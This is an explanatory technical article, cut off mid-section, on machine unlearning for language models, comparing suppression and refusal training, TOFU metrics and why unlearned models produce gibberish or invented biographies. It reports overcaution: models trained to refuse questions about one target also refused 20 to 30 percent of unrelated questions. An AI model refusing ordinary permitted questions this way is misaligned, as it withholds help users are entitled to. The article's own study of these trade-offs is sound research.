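# Machine unlearning by refusal training: how answers about the forgotten subject get worse, and the remedies

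## What unlearning asks of a language model, and what the model may say afterwards

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen part of its training data. Much of the early work dealt with classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed list of labels. After unlearning, a classifier still picks from that list, so a picture it used to label "cat" may now be labeled "dog". A large language model produces free text instead. After a developer makes it forget a person, it must still respond in some way when a user types that person's name, and the training method largely determines how.

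Privacy law is the best-known motive for unlearning. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Many researchers think this also covers models trained on those data, although Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this reading is still open to debate. Publishers and artists also have reasons to want unlearning, since a model can reproduce passages of a novel or draw a protected character. Another motive is to remove dangerous knowledge. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) mention in *Negative Preference Optimization* the worry that an assistant for biologists might help someone overcome a bottleneck in building a biological weapon.

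The obvious remedy is to delete the offending documents and train again from the start, which produces a *retrained model*. Most of the field treats this as the ideal, but few developers can afford it. They would have to find every document about the person in a corpus of trillions of words, discard all the earlier training, and do it again for the next claimant. Regulators partly accept this. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, lets developers retrain periodically so that one run serves many requests, and expects output filters where retraining would be disproportionate, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. But supervisory authorities might still order retraining where a developer broke the law in training the model, according to the summary of the European Data Protection Board's position in the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion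 28/2024*.

Even the ideal is not precisely defined. Bogen and colleagues use Spider-Man as an example. A developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of him may leave in photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would remove far more than anyone asked for.

### The forget set, the retain set and the loss

In practice, developers fine-tune the finished model, giving it a short extra round of training on a few thousand examples. Suppose the *target*, the thing to forget, is Peter Parker, Spider-Man's alter ego. The developer writes a *forget set* of questions and answers about him. The *retain set* holds examples whose answers should stay as they were. The most easily damaged of these are *neighbour questions*, which are close to the target but should still get a normal answer. One example is "How are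 Gamora and Nebula related?" Both are Marvel characters, but the question has nothing to do with Peter Parker, so the model should still answer that they are adoptive sisters.

Forgetting a whole person is harder than forgetting a sentence. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that developers usually turn the first task into the second by collecting many samples about the person, but must also manage the person's connections to other people. These collections get large, as in *OPT-OUT*, where Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) turned popular Wikipedia pages into about 647 question-answer pairs for each subject. They also gave each of their 20 targets ten neighbours.

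A superhero is an awkward target for unlearning because so many documents mention him. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) ask what it would mean to forget such a person, and they expect real requests to come from people who appear only a few times in the training data. But any reader can judge an answer about Peter Parker at a glance.

Fine-tuning lowers a number, the loss, by adjusting the model's weights. For unlearning the loss nearly always has this shape:

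$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_F) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_R)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $D_F$ for the forget set and $D_R$ for the retain set. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model has stopped giving the old answers about the target, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is low when it still gives the right answers elsewhere. The developer picks $\lambda$, which sets how much $L_{\text{retain}}$ counts relative to $L_{\text{forget}}$. If $\lambda$ is zero, nothing protects the other answers, and if it is very large, the model hardly changes.

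The retain term is usually the ordinary training loss, the average of $-\log p(y \mid x; \theta)$ over the retain set, where $x$ is a question, $y$ its normal answer and $p$ the probability that the model gives to that answer. Some developers instead penalise any shift in the model's next-word probabilities on the retain set, which they measure by a quantity called KL divergence. Most of the disagreement between methods concerns the forget term. Four versions recur:

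- **Gradient ascent** runs training backwards on the forget set. It pushes the ordinary loss up instead of down, so the old answer becomes less and less probable.
- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** pushes in the same direction but compares each old answer's probability with what the original model gave it, and eases off once that answer has become unlikely. Zhang and colleagues designed it because gradient ascent has no floor and soon wrecks the model.
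- **"I don't know" fine-tuning** keeps the questions in the forget set, swaps their answers for refusals, and then trains in the normal way.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** works on pairs of answers to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. In unlearning, the refusal is usually the preferred answer and the old answer the rejected one.

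Gradient ascent and NPO are forms of *suppression* because they lower the probability of the old answer without specifying a replacement. "I don't know" fine-tuning and DPO with refusals are forms of *refusal training*. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call suppression untargeted unlearning and refusal training targeted unlearning, because in refusal training the developer specifies the reply. These terms vary between papers. Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" for any method that makes unwanted content rarer in the output, including refusals. The baseline that Maini and colleagues label "Preference Optimization" is "I don't know" fine-tuning; they tried the original DPO loss but found it unstable.

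The training objective does not require the new answer to be a refusal. Zhang and colleagues describe a forget term that works with any "uninformed" reply, whether "I don't know" or sensible-looking false information. *Relinking* means training the model to associate the target's name with a different, plausible answer.

### Four replies to one question

Imagine four models, each of which has unlearned Peter Parker by a different route, and ask each of them "Who is Peter Parker?"

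| Kind of answer | Imagined reply | Who picked the content |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | "Peter Parker is a a running running running running" | Nobody |
| Invented biography | "Peter Parker, born in Leeds in 1948, was a marine engineer who wrote two books on harbour design." | Nobody |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I have no information about Peter Parker and cannot answer." | The developer |
| Replacement answer | "Peter Parker is a British stage actor." | The developer |

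Some unlearned models do produce gibberish. Maini and colleagues show a model's reply about a made-up author trailing off into "running running running" after two passes of gradient ascent with a retain term for stability. Invented answers look more normal. When Yuan and colleagues asked a model unlearned with NPO to name an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, it gave the wrong name in a fluent sentence.

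A reader may be unable to tell an invented biography from a replacement answer. But a developer who trains a model to give a replacement can read it beforehand and make sure it harms nobody, whereas no one has checked an invented answer, and rewording the question may produce a different one.

Which reply is best depends on who is asking. An ordinary user wants a readable, honest answer, and a refusal does well here because it leads the user to look elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues judge refusals the more user-friendly option for similar reasons. The invented biography serves the user worst, since nothing in it shows that it is false. But the same user will also ask about Gamora and Nebula, and a model that refuses that question too becomes less useful without protecting privacy any better.

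Someone who asks a company to forget them may also have a stake in what the model says in place of the true details, as a Norwegian case suggests. In March 2025 the privacy group NOYB filed a complaint against OpenAI after ChatGPT named a Norwegian man and falsely stated that he had murdered two of his children. As Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) recount in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, the output mixed the fabrication with details resembling his real life, and NOYB alleged a breach of the GDPR's accuracy principle. Unlearning had no part in that case, but a method that leaves a model inventing biographies could produce similar output about the people who asked to be forgotten. A replacement answer about a living person is also a false statement, though a milder one. A refusal looks safest for these people, but refusing for only one name hints that the name is on a list. The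 CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to blacklists of people who have exercised their rights.

A safety team cares much less about wording. If the model is supposed to forget how to obtain a pathogen, gibberish is acceptable and a polite refusal proves little, because the team needs to know whether anyone can still extract the knowledge. Maini and colleagues ask how an evaluator can tell whether the information is gone when a model always abstains. Bogen and colleagues add that a user can paste the missing facts into the prompt, and the model may then reason with them as if it had never unlearned them.

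### Which complaint came first

SNAP, the version of *OPT-OUT* that Choi and colleagues first released in June 2024, is a poor source for the claim that refusal training makes answers worse, because it proposed refusals as the remedy. Choi and colleagues argued that cutting the links between a target and the facts around it leaves the model giving undesirable answers about the target, such as describing Harry Potter as a British actor. They instead trained the model to reply that it could not answer, and named these replies *obliterated responses*. They did concede that the knowledge stays in the weights.

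Most of the arguments against refusals came from later work. Within months, Yuan and colleagues reported that refusal training can leave a model "overly ignorant" and that the usual retain terms do not prevent this.

### TOFU and its two scores

To grade an unlearned model against the ideal, an evaluator needs a retrained model, but retraining a large model without Peter Parker just for this comparison is impractical. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) avoids the problem by first teaching a model the knowledge it will later have to forget. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fixed each author's birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance, because GPT-4 otherwise kept producing writers born around 1975 with "whispers" and "shadows" in their titles. They then fine-tuned a small model on all 4,000 pairs and set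 the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. A second copy, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, serves as the retrained model and takes little compute to produce.

The first score, *forget quality*, starts from a truth ratio for each question in the forget set:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}}$$

with every probability adjusted for the answer's length. One question asks for an author's genre; the reworded correct answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. A ratio well below 1 means that the model still leans towards the truth. The evaluator computes the ratios for the unlearned model and for the copy that never saw the forgotten authors, which gives two distributions, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between their cumulative curves. Forget quality is the test's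 p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. High is good. Before any unlearning, the model trained on everything scored about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ against the copy that had never seen 20 of the authors.

*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) counts any p-value above 0.05 as successful unlearning. This threshold is a convention, and it is fairly lenient on the smallest task, where 40 questions give the test little power to detect a difference. Even so, none of the four baselines that Maini and colleagues tried exceeded 0.05 on that task.

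*Model utility*, the second score, measures how well the model retains what it was not meant to forget. The test questions come from three sets, increasingly distant from the target: the other fictitious authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. On each set the evaluator measures the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's reply and that answer (ROUGE), and a version of the truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one very low score reduces it sharply. Eight values of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of about 0.08. When Maini and colleagues unlearned ten authors with gradient ascent plus a retain term, performance fell most on the other fictitious authors, less on real ones, and hardly at all on world facts.

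*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning, and researchers were still reporting its scores in October 2026, as in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026). Papers reuse the names of the scores more often than the definitions. Choi and colleagues also report a "forget quality" for real people, but they calculate it as the harmonic mean of three measures on the forget set, because there is no model trained without those people to compare against.

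TOFU's standard scores don't measure what a model says about its target. Forget quality uses the probabilities that the model gives to prepared answers, not the text it writes. Model utility does take written text into account, but leaves out the forget set. A model could therefore score well on both and still answer "Who is Peter Parker?" with any of the four replies. The standard of comparison doesn't show how a model should reply either, because a model that was never trained on an author will often make one up.

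## Why suppressing a fact leaves odd or invented answers

Gradient ascent and NPO make the old answer less likely without teaching the model a replacement, but the model still has to produce some text when a user asks about Peter Parker. Much of what it writes results from how language models turn scores into probabilities.

### Where the lost probability goes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

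$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the old answer loses goes to other tokens. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, worked out how gradient ascent shares it out. The log-probability of the old token is $z_{\text{old}} - \log \sum_u e^{z_u}$, and the derivative of that last logarithm with respect to any score $z_v$ is simply $p_v$. Gradient ascent lowers the log-probability, so a step of size $\eta$ pushes the scores by

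$$\Delta z_{\text{old}} = -\eta\,(1 - p_{\text{old}}), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\, p_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

The old token's score falls, and every other token's score rises in proportion to the probability it already had, so the second most likely token gains most.

This example uses made-up numbers and assumes that the text "Peter Parker is" has only four possible continuations, each a single token. Gradient ascent changes the proportions among the three continuations other than "Spider-Man", whereas deleting "Spider-Man" and rescaling the rest would preserve them. The last column shows the result of applying the two formulas above twelve times with $\eta = 1$.

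| Continuation | Original model | "Spider-Man" deleted, rest rescaled | After twelve steps of gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 |
| an actor | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| a musician | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| noise | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The answer "actor" started with a score barely above that of "musician", but each training step raised its score by slightly more, and the gap compounded. The model now answers fairly confidently that Peter Parker is an actor, although nobody trained it to say so and the original model gave that answer a 5% probability.

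In real training, the scores won't follow these formulas exactly, because they change only through weights that all tokens and questions share. But the pattern has some theoretical support. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves, for a simplified model, that one step of gradient ascent always raises the probability of the most likely token other than the suppressed one. The effect gets worse as training continues, because the less likely the suppressed token already is, the more probability all the other tokens lose to the most likely one. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* named this the *squeezing effect* and used it to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the preferred answers less likely.

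Cha and colleagues proposed an inverted hinge loss that deliberately raises the probability of the runner-up token. The loss is $1 + p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{runner-up}}$, which falls as the runner-up gains probability relative to the old token and cannot go below zero. This lower bound prevents the runaway training described below. The loss does not prevent invented answers, though, since in the Peter Parker example it would train the model to say "an actor".

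### From paraphrase to gibberish

The table treats the four continuations as four different claims, but the next most likely continuation often just rewords the suppressed one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO to make a small Llama model forget 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors, then asked it in which language one of them, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes. The old answer was that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. The new one was "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the old wording dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, so by those measures the model had forgotten most of the answer.

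To check whether this happened by chance, Li and colleagues sampled many answers from the original model, sorted them by probability into three bands, and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the old answer. The most likely band was the closest. NPO's answers scored only slightly below that band and far above those of a retrained model. During training, both gradient ascent and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely band. It stayed high under NPO but later collapsed under gradient ascent, along with the probability of everything else.

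Their remedy is to suppress the model's most likely alternatives as well as the old answer. This helps somewhat. On the same task, the better of their two versions scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for a retrained model. But the method still only suppresses answers, so the developer hasn't chosen what the model will output instead.

The later collapse comes from the factor $1 - p_{\text{old}}$ in the first formula. When "Spider-Man" has a probability of 0.90, the push on its score is only 0.10. When the probability has fallen to 0.01, the push is 0.99. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens that the model has already stopped producing. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) attributes most of the excess to this weighting, and finds damage to other data about as large as the intended damage to the forget set. The push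 never fades, so training never settles. When *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) tested plain gradient ascent, the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps, model utility ended at 0.000 and the output was noise. Adding a retain term does not reliably prevent this. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) shows gibberish from models trained with one. It attributes the gibberish to a forget loss that can fall without limit and so does not reward preserving any of the original model.

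NPO has a brake, but a soft one. Its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$w = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{current probability of the old answer}}{\text{its probability in the original model}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer sets. At the start $r$ is 1 and so is $w$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely still gets 77% of the full push, and one that has become ten billion times less likely gets 18%. The probability of a long answer is a product over all its tokens, so falls of that size are not unusual. A model can take a lot of damage before the brake bites.

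Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, call this process a "probability seesaw". They compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning. Llama 2 had several plausible candidates, so suppressing the top token first let the second one take its place, as the formulas predict. Under gradient ascent, the process continued until the probability ended up on random tokens. Google's Gemma had one dominant candidate, so suppressing it immediately spread the probability almost evenly over random tokens.

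That second stage in Llama 2 needs an explanation, because gradient ascent on a single question never lowers the probability of the runner-up token. It probably happens because the forget set holds hundreds of answers, and a token that replaces the original in one answer is often an original token in another, where gradient ascent lowers its probability. Gradient ascent also lowers the probability of words like "is" and "the", which appear in nearly every answer about Peter Parker and which the model needs to write a sentence about anything.

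The gibberish comes in two kinds. When probability has piled up on one token regardless of the preceding text, the model repeats that token, such as "always" in Li and colleagues' results and "at" in Xu and colleagues'. When probability has spread out, the output looks more like the NPO reply "bHs she San's his el friend/li/g", which should have stated the profession of an author's father. The squeezing account fits the repetition and the seesaw account, with its random tokens, fits the scrambled text, but neither predicts very well which kind a given model will produce.

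Xu and colleagues also examined what each layer of the models would predict if it were the last, using the prompt "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is". In the original model, the layers predicted "address" and "location", and then part of the actual address in Colombia. In the NPO model, "address" appeared before the 20th layer, but nothing related followed, and from there on the prediction was "at". On this one prompt, the early layers still represented the topic of the question, and the failure came in later layers.

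A model can answer in gibberish and still retain the knowledge. When Xu and colleagues converted the weights from float16 to bfloat16, a coarser number format, their measure of forgetting fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO, and some replies contained the private details again.

### Grading the answers about forgotten authors

Gibberish scores very well on some of the usual metrics. The reply made up of "always" scored 0.00 for the old answer's probability, for word overlap, and for Li and colleagues' version of the truth ratio, where lower is better. Perplexity, which is low when each word is easy to predict from the ones before, also fails to catch gibberish, because a repeated word such as "at" is easy to predict. On a set of private facts about invented people, Xu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 1.33 for gradient ascent with a retain term, against 8.60 for the original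 model. GPT-4o rated the same output 1.01 out of 5 for fluency and 1.00 for relevance. Three human volunteers gave similar fluency marks, 1.02 for gradient ascent and 1.18 for NPO.

When Xu and colleagues paired NPO with a KL-divergence retain term instead of the ordinary training loss, fluency on that dataset rose from 1.12 to 4.65. But the share of retained facts that the model still knew fell to 0.35, compared with 0.45 with the ordinary loss and 0.98 before unlearning.

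*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, by Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, has the most useful comparison. It proposes two metrics to evaluate the text a model writes about the subject it was trained to forget, which TOFU's two scores don't measure.

*Forget Utility* is the share of answers about the forgotten authors that make sense. GPT-4o mini reads each question and answer and gives a 0 if the answer is gibberish, fails to address the question or contradicts it, for instance by changing the author's name. All other answers get a 1, including coherent refusals and fluent but false answers.

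*Cleanness Indistinguishability* compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. A small classifier estimates the probability that each answer is not gibberish. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which TOFU applies to truth ratios, then compares the two models' distributions of these probabilities. The result is again a p-value, and a high one means the test found no significant difference in how clean the models' text is. Mekala and colleagues treat this as a privacy measure, because if a model produces gibberish about only one name, an outsider can guess that the name was in the training data.

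These are their results for Llama 2 7B after it unlearned 20 of the 200 authors:

| Model | Forget quality | Cleanness Indistinguishability | Model utility | Forget Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.003 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻¹⁴⁹ | 0.64 | 0.01 |
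| NPO | 0.68 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO, which trains plausible substitute answers | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

After NPO, only a fifth of the model's answers about the forgotten authors make sense, even though the model does very well on the standard scores. It passes the forgetting test at 0.68 against a threshold of 0.05, and its model utility is if anything higher than before.

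The same paper gives two values for NPO's Forget Utility. The detailed results over three random seeds support 0.20, but a table of ablations lists 0.52, with the same forget quality and model utility. Both are lower than the 0.65 for refusals, so the ranking holds, but the size of the gap is less certain.

Answers with a low Forget Utility can still be readable. The classifier gave NPO's answers an average cleanness of 0.72, which would be unlikely if four-fifths of them were gibberish, so many must have been readable sentences that didn't fit the question. This is clearer on the smallest task, forgetting two authors, where NPO's text was as clean as the retrained model's but only 65% of its answers were sensible.

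Plain gradient ascent had hardly forgotten anything, which probably explains why its Forget Utility of 0.97 seems to contradict everything above. Mekala and colleagues chose each method's settings by trading forget quality against model utility, and the best compromise for gradient ascent on this task left forget quality at 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. With ten authors to forget, the chosen run forgot more, and Forget Utility was 0.16. It was zero on a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 20 authors to forget.

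NPO's results also depend on the size of the task. Its Forget Utility fell from 0.65 with two authors to 0.35 with ten and 0.20 with twenty, which fits the idea that damage builds up as training on more answers changes the same weights. The score for refusals fell less, from 1.00 to 0.66 and 0.65. The two-author result for refusals also shows a weakness in the cleanness test. Every answer was sensible and the text was clean, but the p-value was still 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. The test detects any difference from the retrained model, and stock refusals differ from that model's answers even when nothing is wrong with them.

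### A retrained model makes things up as well

A retrained model gets a perfect Forget Utility, but that score doesn't measure whether its answers are true. Yuan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge the retrained TOFU model's answers about authors it had never seen. GPT-4o classed the answers to 74% of the questions as hallucinations, plausible statements with no basis in fact. When asked what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents do, the retrained model answered that her father was a renowned makeup artist and her mother a research scientist. In the full dataset, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed.

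An unlearning method that perfectly matched the ideal, a model retrained without the forgotten data, would also give that model's invented answers. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that under the usual framework, false answers about forgotten people are acceptable because the retrained model gives them too. It suggests that the fine-tuning that first taught the model about these people may be at fault. TOFU's design makes that plausible, because the retrained model has just been trained on thousands of questions about authors, each followed by a confident answer, and a new question about an unknown author looks exactly like the others. A model retrained from scratch on ordinary text might behave differently, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, nobody can predict how.

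There are legal and practical objections to invented answers. A person who asked for deletion and then reads a false biography of themselves can't tell whether the unlearning caused it or the model would have made it up anyway. Other people may believe the biography and repeat it. The person may then have to publish the true facts to correct it, which defeats the purpose of having them removed.

Even the retrained model, which is the ideal for unlearning, doesn't always fail in the same way. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tests a series of models on one TOFU question, whose correct answer is that Hsiao Yun-Hwa is part of the LGBTQ+ community. The retrained model fell into meaningless repetition rather than inventing an answer. Two models unlearned with forget sets generated by other methods still gave the true answer. The paper builds its own forget set by asking the model what it knows about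 the target, and only the full version of that procedure led to an admission of uncertainty. With one component removed, the model gave the true answer, and with another removed, it stated a false attribute. One question about one author can't show how often models invent answers, but the results suggest that the kind of answer depends on the questions in the forget set as well as on the loss.

### Metrics for repetition, drift and contradiction

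Yuan and colleagues added three measurements of the text itself to the usual word overlap and probability.

**Token entropy** catches repetition. If token $w_i$ makes up a fraction $f(w_i)$ of an answer that is $n$ tokens long, then

$$\text{TE} = \frac{-\sum_i f(w_i)\log_2 f(w_i)}{\log_2 n}$$

A measure of token variety gives eight different tokens a score of 1 and one token repeated eight times a score of 0. One model, unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term, correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then continued with "work work work work". Its word overlap with the right answer was still perfect because the output contained every word of that answer.

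**Cosine similarity** compares the meaning of an answer before and after unlearning. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the metric is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, with negative values set to zero. The metric detects padding, such as when an NPO model was asked how many novels the author Yevgeny Grimkov has published and gave a short answer followed by a rambling list of titles, some repeated.

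The **entailment score** measures whether the model's answers are factually correct. A classifier decides whether each answer implies the correct answer, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is the share of answers that imply it. It should be high on the retain set and low on the forget set. A wrong name lowers the score even if the rest of the sentence is perfect.

Together they are good at finding damage to answers that should have stayed the same, but less good at distinguishing the four kinds of reply about the target. On the forget set, a refusal, a string of nonsense and a confident false answer all fail to imply the truth, so all three get the low entailment score that counts as success.

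### Training for no answer

If imitating a retrained model means imitating its inventions, a developer can choose another model to imitate. Yuan and colleagues chose one with random weights, which knows nothing about anyone and gives every token roughly the same probability. Their maximum-entropy loss measures how far the model's predictions are from that:

$$L_{\text{ME}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, U_K) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\log K - H(P_t)\big)$$

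$P_t$ is the model's distribution for the $t$-th token, $U_K$ is the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely. The sum covers the tokens of both the question and the answer. In the Peter Parker example, this loss would move the probability of each of the four continuations towards 0.25, so the second most likely continuation could not replace the suppressed one. The loss also has a minimum of zero, which it reaches when the distribution is uniform, and it then stops changing the model.

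The test used real people about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct could already answer questions well. Twenty were to be forgotten, twenty formed the retain set, and twenty were left out of training to show how well the model still answered questions about similar people. Every method in this table has an ordinary retain term. Forget efficacy is 1 minus the average of the forget-set metrics, so higher is better for every score in the table.

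| Model | Forget efficacy | Utility on similar people | Average of five general benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Yuan and colleagues suspect that performance on TriviaQA fell so far under the other methods because its short factual questions resemble those in the forget set. Maximum entropy produced more forgetting and did much less damage, which makes it by far the strongest of these suppression methods.

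If training fully succeeded, such a model would answer questions about the people it forgot with random tokens. The method therefore avoids invented biographies by aiming for gibberish. Yuan and colleagues leave token entropy out of forget efficacy, so gibberish doesn't lower the score. That may suit a safety team, but not someone who asks the model about Peter Parker.

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, wanted to get rid of invention while keeping the text readable. Their method, *attention shifting*, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In a sentence such as "her father was a hairdresser", most of the weight goes to "father" and "hairdresser" and little to "was" and "a". The training goes as follows:

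1. Mask each token in a forget-set example in turn, and measure how much the uncertainty of the model's prediction changes. Tokens above a set threshold count as carrying the fact.
2. Take the original model's attention weights, multiply those on the fact-bearing tokens by $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and rescale so that all the weights again add up to 1. If "father" had a weight of 0.6 and everything else 0.4, then $\lambda = 0.5$ brings it down to about 0.43.
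3. Train small added modules, about 12 million parameters in all, until the model's attention matches these altered weights.
4. On the retain set do the reverse, and train the model to put slightly more weight on the important tokens.

Tan and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether the answers reproduced the old facts or invented something false but coherent. In a test with five TOFU authors to forget, attention shifting scored 0% on both. The rate of invention rose to between 5% and 7% when they reworded the questions or added noise to them. Accuracy on the other fictitious authors rose by 0.06, and accuracy on real-world facts fell by 0.03.

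The unlearned models gave different answers when asked where the author Evelyn Desmet was born (Brussels). The model unlearned with gradient ascent and a retain term produced a fragment about "a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth". The one trained with the inverted hinge loss began with garbled text and then called Desmet a Belgian author, which partly reveals the answer. With a third method, which subtracts the scores of a small helper model trained on the target, the answer was London. The model unlearned with attention shifting answered "Nobody knows."

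The helper-model method, which answered "London", had the best forget quality of all the methods Tan and colleagues tested, at 0.89, while attention shifting scored 0.17. They argue that this gap reflects a weakness in the metric more than in their method, because forget quality measures resemblance to a retrained model, and a retrained model would also have made up a birthplace. Yuan and colleagues' findings about retrained models support this argument, although 0.17 is still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

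The zero for invention, however, slightly understates the problem. GPT-4 checked for coherent false statements, so answers that broke off into nonsense passed. For example, a question about another author's birth got "Jaime was born on" followed by garbled text. Answering "Nobody knows", as opposed to "I don't know", is also not quite true. Tan and colleagues say that traces of the knowledge may survive inside the model and that further fine-tuning can bring it back. They also report better results on TOFU's tidy biographies than on messy web text, where it is harder to work out which tokens carry the fact.

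Neither maximum entropy nor attention shifting trains the model to give a particular answer, so the model will admit ignorance in readable text only as a by-product, if at all. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes such an admission in its definition of honest unlearning. The most direct way to get it is to train the model to refuse.

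## How a model is trained to refuse

SNAP trains a model on questions about the target, each paired with a reply that declines to answer. Choi and colleagues call these pairs *negative instructions*. With Peter Parker as the target, they went through four steps:

1. GPT-4 wrote the questions, 30 per request. Some prompts asked for factual questions, others for open-ended ones or for questions about his relationships with other characters. Two types of prompt told GPT-4 to replace his name with a description, such as "the web-slinging hero of New York". Six types of prompt with ten requests each yield up to 1,800 questions.
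2. They dropped near-duplicates, meaning questions whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.75 with another question's.
3. GPT-3.5 wrote a reply to each remaining question, under instructions to state that it had no access to the information and so could not answer.
4. They fine-tuned the model on about 100 of these pairs. They also trained it on neighbour questions with normal answers and penalised large changes to the weights. The whole run took about two hours on one GPU.

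GPT-3.5 saw each question, so most of the refusals fit the question asked. When asked what material Spider-Man's web-shooters are made of, the model should reply that it has no access to information about Spider-Man's web-shooters. The questions that don't name him are meant to stop users from getting round the refusal by describing him. But a model can only refuse such a question if it still recognises the person described, so this part of the training relies on the model keeping some of what it is meant to forget.

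Choi and colleagues themselves checked a sample of 100 generated questions. They judged that 96.3% were about the target, but only 78.7% were of the type requested in the prompt.

### SNAP's results

After training, Llama-2-7B refused 94% of the questions about the target and answered 96% of the neighbour questions. It did worse on questions unrelated to Marvel, refusing 20% of them, and Mistral-7B refused 30%. Those rates are high for models trained to forget one superhero. Llama probably did better on the neighbour questions because it had trained on similar ones. In *OPT-OUT*, the later version of the paper, Choi and colleagues added 50,000 general instructions to the training data.

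The score for unrelated questions counts any reply that isn't a refusal, whether or not it is correct. For example, it would count a sample reply from the unlearned Mistral model that explains the English Premier League quite well until it states that the top team is "crowned the champions League".

Choi and colleagues also tested the method on a real person, Bill Gates, for whom they built the neighbour questions differently. GPT-4 first listed the ten people and ten organisations most closely related to him, including Paul Allen, Warren Buffett and Microsoft, and the neighbour questions came from that list. Most of the questions about Gates were factual or open-ended, and 22% concerned relationships, compared with about half of those about the Marvel characters Black Panther and Doctor Strange.

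In practice, unlearning requests would arrive one at a time, so Choi and colleagues also tried unlearning targets in sequence, adding Black Panther and Doctor Strange. In their sample replies, the model gives well-formed refusals about all three characters but still answers that Quicksilver and Scarlet Witch are siblings. These samples illustrate successful refusals but don't show how often the model produces them after several rounds.

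### Asking for refusals in the prompt

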